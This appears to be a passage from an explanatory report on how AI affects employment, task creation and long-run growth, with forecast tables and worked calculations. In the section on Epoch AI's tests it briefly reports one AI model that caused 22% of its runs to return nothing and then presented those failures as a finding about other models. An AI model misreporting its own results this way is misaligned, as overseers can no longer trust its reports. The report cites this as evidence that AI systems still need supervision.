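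Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. The two groups of occupations had started to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, and controlling for the education each occupation requires shrinks the gap. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out, or when interest rates and remote work are accounted for. Interest rates alone also would not predict where the declines occur. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help with tasks.

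The Danish studies suggest that AI adoption explains only part of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to adoption. Some of the remainder could be due to AI if firms stop hiring juniors because they expect to need fewer of them soon.

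The ADP results could also miss new work. The main sample includes only firms present throughout the period from January 2021, so it excludes a start-up founded in 2023 to sell AI services. The results hold up when firms are allowed to enter and leave the sample, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay, and the Danish central bank's study found no effect on wages. But the business school IESE (2025) summarises a working paper that found wages declining in the most exposed US industries, especially for junior employees. If that result is right, studies that count only jobs understate the loss to young workers.

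Individual firms are replacing some labour with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that this switch cut costs by a factor of 20 to 25. The paper warns that its results do not measure total demand for labour, which could rise if firms need enough new people to deploy and maintain AI systems.

### What steady employment leaves open

Total employment shows no clear effect of AI. In the ADP sample, employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) also describes stable overall employment and falling employment among young people in exposed jobs. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarizes a survey of senior executives, more than 90% of whom saw no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the previous three years.

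A forecaster can't tell from employment figures whether AI has automated little or new tasks have replaced those it automated. The table gives three invented economies that each start with 100 jobs.

| What happened | Jobs' worth of work automated | New tasks for people | Extra work on old tasks | Jobs at the end | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Much automation, offset by new tasks | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
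| Much automation, offset by higher demand | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

All three economies end with 100 jobs, but they imply different futures. In the first, the effects of large-scale automation are still to come. The second has already replaced a tenth of its work with new tasks. The third depends on customers wanting more and more of what people already do.

Radiologists seem to have kept their jobs largely because there was more of their existing work to do and AI did only part of it. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that more than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because an ageing population needs more scans.

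Total employment also depends on how many people want to work. An office worker who loses a job to AI and then drives a delivery van counts as employed before and after, even if the van job pays half as much and involves no new task.

A large shortfall among young workers could fail to show up in total employment. If 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations would normally make up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall in that group is about 0.6% of total employment, spread over three and a half years, and some of those people will have found jobs elsewhere.

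So far, the first row best fits the economy as a whole. If AI was used in only about 1.4% of task instances in mid-2026, it can't have automated a tenth of all work, especially since many of those instances still involved a person. Bick and colleagues likewise describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with fewer than half of workers using generative AI in most occupations and tasks. The second row could still fit a few occupations.

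AI has automated so little work that R is almost impossible to estimate from its record. Suppose AI has automated 1% of work and created new tasks for people equal to 0.5% of work, so that R is 0.5. If each figure could be off by up to 0.3 percentage points, R could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.14. The arrival rate of new work is easier to bound. Neither the Danish survey nor Anthropic's 27% suggests that AI is adding new work across the economy faster than the historical rate of 0.4% a year, so there is no good reason yet to raise that rate in a forecast.

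## A 2030 forecast run with different amounts of task creation

AI's record so far is too short to estimate the reinstatement ratio (R) precisely, but a forecaster can test how much R matters by running the same forecast with several values. The model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 allows this because it takes R as an input. It covers the US economy up to the start of 2030 and compares each forecast with a no-AI baseline in which GDP grows by 2% a year.

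### Five inputs and three scenarios

The model has five AI inputs. The first three are the share of labour tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks that firms do with AI, and the saving on each instance. The TFP gain is the product of these three and the labour share, as in the cost-saving formula. The fourth input is the automation share, which is the fraction of instances done with AI that AI completes without a worker, and the fifth is R. The last two don't affect TFP, but they determine how much work moves to machines, and so how much capital firms need and how much income workers receive.

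| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per instance (log points) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| R | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
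| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario's R of 0.5 is close to the estimate for the United States since 1987. The other two values are assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, gives the example of a nurse whose new tasks include checking how well an AI system triages patients. In the extreme scenario, AI creates essentially no new knowledge work of this kind for people.

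New tasks in the model arise only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), because only those lose tasks to AI. Each new task costs the same per unit as the tasks people already do. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, it replaces an old task that machines did, so it adds neither variety nor another weak link. Workers start doing it as soon as it appears.

GDP rises most in the scenario with the lowest R, but the table can't show how much of the difference is due to R, because every other AI input changes too. The scenarios also differ in how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations, which affects unemployment. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios and think none can be ruled out today.

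### Changing only R

The calculation below changes only R and keeps the substantial scenario's AI inputs. It uses the first-order equations from Korinek and colleagues, but the results do not come from their paper. The equations leave out unemployment and the small effect of AI on research.

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of labour task instances (0.30 × 0.40), saves 0.45 log points on each, and automates 75% of them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. The elasticity of capital supply is 3, so the supply of capital rises 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price.

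Take R = 0.25, the scenario's own value. AI automates 0.12 × 0.75, or 9%, of labour tasks. New tasks make up for a quarter of these, so people lose 6.75% on balance. Averaged over all labour tasks, the saving is 0.12 × 0.45, or 0.054 log points. If the rental price of capital stayed the same, firms would want more capital by:

0.054 + (0.75 − 0.5 × 0.45) × 0.09 / 0.4 = 0.172

The 0.054 reflects the additional capital that a more productive economy uses. The 0.75 is 1 − R, the part of automation that new tasks don't offset. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.45 accounts for automated tasks becoming cheaper, which reduces their share of spending when σ is below 1. Dividing by 0.4, capital's share of income, converts the result into a proportional change in the demand for capital.

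The extra demand pushes up the rental price. Each 1% rise in the price increases supply by 3% and reduces demand by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83%, so the price rises by:

0.172 / (3 + 0.83) = 0.045

The capital stock rises by three times as much, or 0.135. The average wage rises by the saving, less the effect of dearer capital:

0.054 − (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.045 = 0.024

The change in the labour share is:

−0.0675 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.45 − 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.045 = −0.062

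The first term is the net loss of tasks. The second is positive because the tasks people keep are now weak links and receive a larger share of spending. The third reflects more expensive capital, which receives a larger share of spending when σ is below 1. Because the result is a proportional change, the labour share falls by 3.6 percentage points, from 60% to 56.4%, rather than by 6.2 points.

GDP is total wages divided by the labour share. With employment unchanged, log GDP therefore rises by 0.024 + 0.062 = 0.086, a gain of 9.0%. The full simulation by Korinek and colleagues gives 8.3%, mainly because some displaced workers are still looking for jobs in 2030.

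The table repeats the calculation for other values of R. All changes are relative to an economy without AI.

| R | GDP (log points) | GDP | Labour share (log points) | Labour share | Capital stock | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.104 | +10.9% | −0.090 | 54.9% | +19.6% | +1.4% |
| 0.25 | +0.086 | +9.0% | −0.062 | 56.4% | +14.4% | +2.4% |
| 0.5 | +0.069 | +7.1% | −0.035 | 57.9% | +9.5% | +3.4% |
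| 1 | +0.033 | +3.4% | +0.020 | 61.2% | +0.3% | +5.5% |

TFP rises by 0.032 log points in every row. The approximation is good enough for this purpose, since solving the model exactly at full employment lowers the GDP figures by less than 0.004 log points.

By the same equations, GDP rises by 0.070 log points more in the published substantial scenario than in the modest one. Lowering R from 0.5 to 0.25 accounts for only part of that gap, 6% if the other inputs are at their modest values and 25% if they are at their substantial values.

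### Why GDP is lower when people gain tasks

When people get more new tasks, less work moves to capital, so the economy adds less capital and produces less. In an example economy with $100 of output, labour tasks are worth $60 and AI automates $5.40 of them. If R is 0, machines do all of that work and the people who used to do it move to other tasks. Firms need more machines, whose output adds to what the workers produce elsewhere. If R is 1, new tasks worth $5.40 employ those people instead, and old machine tasks of the same value disappear, so firms need almost no extra capital.

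The GDP gain is the TFP gain plus capital's 40% share of income multiplied by the growth in capital. At R = 0, capital adds 0.071 log points to the 0.032 from TFP. At R = 1, it adds only 0.001. More generally, the first-order equations imply:

fall in GDP gain = rise in R × share of labour tasks automated × ε / (ε + σ / labour share)

Here ε is the elasticity of capital supply. With the substantial scenario's inputs, raising R by 0.1 lowers GDP by about 0.7%.

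The effect is larger when AI automates more. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27% of labour tasks, and GDP is 43% above its path without AI in the exact solution at full employment. Raising R from 0 to 0.5 cuts the gain to 26%. The published figure of 32.4%, which includes unemployment, would probably fall by less, because new cognitive tasks would also reduce unemployment.

Some of the extra GDP at low R pays for replacing worn-out machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP and that 5% of it wears out each year. At R = 0, replacing the worn-out part of the additional capital would cost about 3.4% of GDP without AI each year, which reduces the gain from 10.9% to about 7.5%. At R = 1 the adjustment is negligible, so the gap in gains between the two cases shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to about 4.

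The average wage rises by 5.5% at R = 1 but only 1.4% at R = 0, the opposite of the pattern for GDP. Even at R = 0, workers as a group earn slightly more than they would without AI. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that even in the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because the larger economy makes up for labour's smaller share.

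That total does not show the large loss for cognitive workers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations earn 31% less in total than they would without AI, and making up the loss would take transfers of about 9% of GDP. Since new tasks in the model belong to these occupations, a higher R would reduce the loss directly.

Tabarrok thinks the adjustment would be easier than this suggests, because a young person can train as a nurse instead of an accountant without losing a job, but he acknowledges that this helps little by 2030. When he ran the scenarios for ten years, only the modest one required a net transfer to keep total labour income from falling, although it has the highest R. The ten-year results should be treated with some caution because Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

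### When capital is scarce

The effect of R on GDP depends on how readily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues chose an elasticity of 3, which is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They reason that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two. The next table shows the results with other elasticities.

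| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, R = 0 | GDP, R = 1 | Average wage, R = 0 | Average wage, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.6% | +3.4% | −2.9% | +5.4% |
| 3 | +10.9% | +3.4% | +1.4% | +5.5% |
| No limit | +13.2% | +3.4% | +5.5% | +5.5% |

If capital were available without limit at its old price, R would not affect the average wage. Workers would receive the whole productivity gain, however many tasks they lost. If the capital stock could not grow, GDP would rise only by the TFP gain, whatever the value of R.

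When capital is scarce, new tasks protect wages. At R = 0, the average wage falls if the elasticity is below about 2.0. This threshold drops to 1.3 at R = 0.25 and 0.6 at R = 0.5. At R = 1, the wage rises at any elasticity.

In one such case, Korinek and colleagues keep the substantial scenario's AI use and savings but set R at 0, the automation share at 90% and the elasticity at 1, and make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take 84% of the GDP gain. Again, this case changes several inputs at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of R alone.

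### If new tasks added value

In the model from Korinek and colleagues, new tasks are worth no more than the work people already do. The model therefore cannot show a gain from new products, unlike models in which new tasks add variety.

Suppose people are 0.45 log points more productive at each new task than at their existing ones, the same gain that AI brings to the instances it performs. At R = 1, the same equations then give a GDP gain of 7.3% instead of 3.4%, and a wage gain of 9.1% instead of 5.5%. TFP also rises by more, because it now includes the benefit of the new work.

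GDP is still lower than the 10.9% gain at R = 0. For new tasks to make up the whole difference, the productivity advantage at each one would have to be:

ε / (ε + σ) = 3 / 3.5 = 0.86 log points

A forecaster who raises R should still lower the GDP forecast unless people are at least about 2.4 times as productive at the new tasks as at their other work. This threshold is the same for any R above zero, but it is rough because a first-order equation is less reliable for such a large change. With an elasticity of capital supply of 1, the threshold drops to 0.67 log points, or about twice the productivity of other work.

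In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), new tasks do raise output. The model also keeps the total number of tasks fixed and has new tasks replace ones that machines could do, but it assumes that the new tasks are valuable enough for every expert to adopt the technology that creates them. Output rises at once, then grows faster because each expert works with more novices, which helps pass on knowledge. The benefit therefore comes from the value of the new tasks and what people learn by doing them, rather than from a larger number of tasks.

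New tasks may also require new capital, as a drone pilot needs a drone and a radiographer needs a scanner. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks use only labour, so the model may exaggerate how much a high R reduces investment. A forecaster who expects many new tasks to need capital should lower their GDP forecast by less than the calculation implies.

### Choosing R for 2030

The historical arrival rate of new work offers a check on the values in the three scenarios. Between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, the share of labour tasks that AI has automated rises by 1.3 percentage points in the modest scenario, 8 in the substantial one and 26 in the extreme one. If new work arrives at 0.4% a year and people do all of it, they gain tasks equal to 1.4% of the total over those three and a half years. R would then be about 1.1, 0.18 and 0.05 respectively.

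These values support the assumption that R is lower when automation is faster, although 0.5 looks low for the modest scenario. At the high arrival rate of 1.2% a year, R in the substantial scenario would be 0.53. A reasonable range for that scenario is therefore 0.18 to 0.53, which gives a GDP gain of 6.9% to 9.6% and a labour share of 55.9% to 58.1%.

Some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. R cannot exceed 1 in the model, and even at 1, cognitive occupations need about 0.4% fewer workers in the substantial scenario because AI helps the remaining workers get more done. A forecaster who expects these occupations to grow would need a model in which R can exceed 1 or demand for their work grows more strongly.

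Uncertainty about R matters less for GDP than uncertainty about AI itself. Korinek and colleagues also ran their model on the expectations of US adults, whom they surveyed in August 2026 about AI's abilities, its use and the job market. The middle half of the GDP gains ran from 3% to 19%, a much wider range than varying R produced. The survey did not ask about new tasks, so every run used an R of 0.25. The middle half of the labour share results ran from 55% to 59%, and varying R within its reasonable range produced a spread more than half as wide.

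## How long new tasks stay with people

Workers in the 2030 model start each new task as soon as it appears. Whether they keep it for two years or twenty hardly affects a forecast that ends in 2030, but it matters a lot for one that runs to 2050, because a task that appears in 2030 does little for wages in 2050 if AI can do it by 2031.

Earlier machines could not take on new kinds of work because each was built for one kind of task. AT&T's mechanical switches, for example, could only connect telephone calls. When a firm had a new kind of job, it hired a person, who might learn it in weeks. Engineers built a machine for the job years later, if there was enough of the work to pay for one. But a single general-purpose AI model can review contracts, write code and answer customers, and a firm can try it on a new job by describing the job in plain English.

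### Arguments about who gets new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their 2018 model that people have a comparative advantage in newer tasks, which tend to be more complex than older ones. This assumption fits history, but the reason is unclear. People may be better at new work in general, or they may have done it only because nobody had yet built a machine for it. In the second case, the advantage disappears once a single AI system can learn most jobs.

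Comparative advantage also protects workers less than it might seem. Even if AI were better than people at every task, firms would leave some tasks to people while computing power was scarce, because they would use AI where its lead was largest. But no firm would pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work, so pay for that work would fall as computing became cheaper.

In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind objects to the assumption that new tasks will go to people. He accepts economists' common answer to fears of automation, that there is no fixed amount of work to be done, but argues that machines may be the better choice for the additional tasks too. His objection shows that the common answer is incomplete. It doesn't show that machines will be the better choice, which depends on how quickly they learn.

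In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat how long new tasks stay with people as a question about how complex human work can get. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over ever more complex ones. If complexity has no upper bound and enough work is highly complex, people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Trammell and Korinek's point that people have a finite set of abilities favours the case with a limit.

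Wages can also fall well before full automation, because they depend on a race between automation and investment in machines. A small calculation, which is not from Korinek and Suh, shows how. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task machines can do, and that people do only the fraction h of tasks that machines can't. With k machines per worker:

output per worker = 1 / (h² + (1 − h)²/k)

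wage = (h × output per worker)²

A wage of 1 is what a worker would produce with no machines at all.

| Tasks only people can do (h) | Machines per worker (k) | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 |
| 10% | 27 | 6.25 |
| 0% | any number | 1 |

If AI takes over most of the remaining human tasks and firms add no machines, the wage falls from 4 to 1 because workers crowd into the few tasks left. If firms triple the number of machines over the same period, the wage rises to 6.25. In the last row, people compete with machines at every task, so the equations no longer apply and a worker is worth exactly as much as one machine, however rich the economy is.

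In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) instead expect people's work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory work shifted from manual labour to operating machines. The Danish survey gives this some support, since about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure people used AI properly.

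Supervision may not replace much of the lost work, though. If one lawyer can supervise AI that does the work of ten, supervision replaces only a tenth of what the ten used to do, unless clients want far more legal work. AI could also learn to do the checking. People may keep that task longest where a law requires a person to take responsibility, or where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

People may keep other work because customers want a person to do it. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, yet people still follow human tournaments. Many patients would rather hear bad news from a doctor than from software. Such work can take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. But few customers care whether a person processed their invoice, and chess supports few professional players. A forecaster who relies on this argument needs to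 estimate how much people would pay for a human to do a job that a machine does equally well.

### Tests on real work

How quickly AI learns new work can partly be tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried models on its own staff's work, which depends on house style, internal tools and judgement. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February trial in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems three tasks and then forecast when they would succeed.

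| Task | Result in February 2026 | When Ho gave AI a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but its predictions were wrong and it lacked features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data | Ho preferred to start again, even after giving about 40 comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | One system copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

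The copying is tedious work that takes Ho about two hours, so what people find easy is a poor guide to what AI will learn early. The dates are one person's judgement and predate the stronger models of late 2026.

Ho did not expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do all of these tasks. If AI wrote better podcast questions than he did, for example, he would put more effort into asking good follow-ups during the recording. A forecast based on a fixed list of tasks, such as his current ones, would therefore give too early a date for job loss. Ho still thought that AI would eventually be able to do the remaining work.

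Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, with six models and 11 tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so the figure doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Errors like this support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a system that misreads its own results still needs a supervisor.

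In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

The scores may understate progress. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and that Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that AI masters, the average score can stay low while AI takes over more of the job.

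Tests on other people's work also show rapid improvement but low success rates. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to do. The best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every criterion in only 3% of tasks on a benchmark of multi-week office projects built from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files.

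All of these are existing kinds of work, and AI companies can train on examples of many of them. A job that nobody has done before has no such examples. But people also have to learn a new job, so the fair comparison is with a capable beginner rather than an experienced employee.

### Longer tasks

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software.

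*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In November, METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

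The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

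A long task is also not necessarily a new one. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train models heavily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. New jobs often start without an agreed standard of success, so it is hard to train models for them this way.

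However, a broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's success rate fell only gradually as tasks got longer. People with relevant job experience judged AI's answers to realistic text-based tasks drawn from O*NET. An answer succeeded if a manager would find it at least minimally sufficient without edits. Compared with a task at the average success rate of 60%, a task ten times as long had a success rate of about 52%, and by the same equation a task a hundred times as long would have a rate of about 45%.

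Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, because AI improves at short and long tasks together. METR's results look more like a crashing wave, in which models go quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length. The results probably differ partly because the studies measure different things. A minimally sufficient text is easier to produce than software that has to run, and one early mistake can make a long piece of software fail.

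Under a rising tide, AI becomes somewhat useful at a new text task early but takes much longer to become reliable. In the O*NET data, AI's success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025, and the failure rate halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, AI would reach 90% success in another four to six years and 99% in 12 to 16. Mertens and colleagues treat continued progress at the recent pace as a fast scenario. But their data end with models from 2025, and AI's results on freelance projects have improved quickly since then.

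These times don't show how long people would keep a task that appears in 2035. If general models improve at all text tasks together, they may do the new task well on the day it appears. People keep it for years only if AI has to learn it separately, from examples or experience that don't exist until somebody does the work.

### Learning from practice

Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays the board game Earthborne Rangers. When the benchmark launched in July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience. Within five months, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that they improved almost as much as people did.

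GPT-6 Astra also does well in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to explore new settings and work out how to solve them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes this as effectively human-level performance. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio notes that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions, so the improvement over them may look larger than it was, though this doesn't affect the comparison with people.

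The results weaken the argument that AI can't learn unfamiliar work, but they come from games, where a player quickly finds out whether a move was good and can freely start again. Someone in a new job as an AI compliance specialist may wait a year to find out whether a policy worked. The evidence so far suggests that AI could learn new tasks quickly where feedback is fast and clear, and that people would keep tasks longer where success takes judgement or time to assess.

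### The arrival-and-lag formula

Much of the outcome depends on λ, the yearly rate at which work moves into new tasks, and T, the number of years AI needs to learn a task after it appears. The rule of thumb below does not come from any of the works cited.

Suppose that people do every new task at first, and that AI can eventually do everything that is more than T years old. Only people can do the work that is newer than that. By the same reasoning as for old job titles, the share of work that is at least T years old is e^(−λT), so the human share settles near:

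h = 1 − e^(−λT)

| Arrival rate (λ) | T = 1 year | T = 5 years | T = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% a year | 0.4% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 1.17% a year | 1.2% | 5.7% | 21% |
| 11.7% a year | 11% | 44% | 90% |

The top two rates are the low and high estimates from US job titles, and the lower one is more appropriate when T is short. The bottom row shows what would happen if AI made new work appear ten times as fast as the higher historical rate.

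If new tasks appear at historical rates and AI takes five years or less to learn each one, new tasks alone would leave people with only a few percent of all work. People would have to keep each new task for 20 years for their share of work, h, to reach 21%. Even a small share could have a large effect on output, since the few remaining human tasks may be weak links that limit it.

The formula gives a level for h but not the date when h will reach it. It assumes that AI eventually learns all old tasks, including physical ones, and h stays higher until then. The formula also describes only what AI can do, so if firms take another ten years to start using AI for a task, people will do a larger share of the work than h.

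Some new tasks may never move to machines, for example because customers want a person. If that is true of a fraction p of new work, the human share settles near p + (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−λT)). With p at 5%, λ at 1.17% and T at five years, the share is 10.4%, compared with 5.7% if p is zero. The economy would take many decades to reach that share, because new work replaces only about 1% of work each year. If AI instead did 60% of new tasks from the start, as Susskind's objection allows, the 5.7% would fall to 2.3%.

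T will also differ between tasks, and the tasks AI learns most slowly affect the human share most. Suppose AI learns 90% of new tasks in one year and needs 50 years for the rest. At λ = 1.17%, the human share is about 5.5%, and the slow tenth accounts for four-fifths of it. Identifying the kinds of new work that AI would learn slowly is therefore more useful to a forecaster than estimating how fast it learns a typical task.

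The reinstatement ratio, R, can be misleading here. Once the human share of work has settled, people gain new tasks about as fast as AI takes over older ones, so R is close to 1 even if that share is small. With λ at 1.17% and T at one year, R is 1.01 while people have just 1.2% of the work.

AI could raise λ, the rate at which work moves into new tasks, by making new products possible or by making customers richer. At ten times the higher historical rate, about 11% of all work would move into new tasks in a year, and there is no sign so far that AI is causing this. The same advances could also shorten T, the time new tasks stay with people. If AI created new work ten times as fast and learned it ten times as fast, the human share h would not change, because h depends only on λ multiplied by T.

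## Long-run growth when some tasks stay with people

Even if people keep only a few percent of all tasks, those tasks can limit total output when σ is below 1. If machines baked unlimited bread but people had to deliver every loaf, customers would get only as much bread as people could deliver.

### The cap on output

Suppose that all tasks have equal weight and that only people can do a fraction h of them. The equation for output adds up one term, y^((σ − 1)/σ), for each task, where y is the amount of work done on it. With σ below 1 the power is negative, so the term shrinks to zero for any task that machines do in unlimited quantity. Only the human tasks remain in the sum. If all L workers move to those tasks and spread out evenly, output is:

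(h × (L/h)^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)) = L × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

The same workers without machines would produce L, so output cannot exceed h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times that of an all-labour economy. The table gives this cap for three human shares, calculated with the arrival-and-lag formula at the higher historical arrival rate. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any of the works cited.

| Years AI needs to learn a new task | Human share (h) | Cap at σ = 0.5 | Cap at σ = 0.3 | Cap at σ = 0.2 |
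|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 23 times | 9 times | 7 times |
| 5 | 5.7% | 308 times | 60 times | 36 times |
| 1 | 1.2% | 6,900 times | 550 times | 250 times |

A small human share thus allows a very large rise in output, but only once. When output nears the cap, it can keep growing only if h falls further, the workforce grows, or people get better at the tasks they still do.

The cap assumes that every worker moves to the tasks machines can't do, so programmers and accountants would have to become electricians or nurses. If nobody moved, the cap would be h^(−σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 and h = 5.7%, that is about 18 times the all-labour level instead of 308.

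Jones and Tonetti assume no movement when they estimate how unlimited software would affect US GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, and with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, making it unlimited would raise GDP by only about 2%. If cognitive work accounted for a third of GDP and all of it became unlimited, GDP would rise by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 20% at σ = 0.3.

Their evidence for a low σ includes the history of computers. Information technology's share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. When one complement becomes plentiful, its share of income falls in this way. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, gives Jones's value as 0.2.

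### Steady growth from continuing automation

The cap rises whenever machines take over another human task, so growth can continue as long as automation does. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked whether growth could continue this way without speeding up. In their model, the productivity of people and machines at each task stays constant, and the modeller sets the pace of automation.

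Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year. By the formula for the cap, output per person then grows by 2%/(1 − σ), or 4% a year at σ = 0.5, provided people save enough to keep machines plentiful. Growth would stay at 4% even as the economy went from half automated to 99% automated, because reducing the share of tasks done by people from 2% to 1% raises output by the same proportion, and takes as long, as reducing it from 50% to 25%.

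Growth can explode in Jones and Tonetti's framework if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Machines can then build more machines without human labour, and research can make each machine more productive. They assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock starts at 2.5 years of output. If machines do everything, growth is 20%/2.5 − 5%, or 3% a year. If research doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. If people still did some essential tasks, the same doublings would raise output at most to the cap.

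Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". A forecaster who expects explosive growth therefore has to argue that no such task will remain with people, or that the few that do will disappear very quickly.

### How much past growth came from automation

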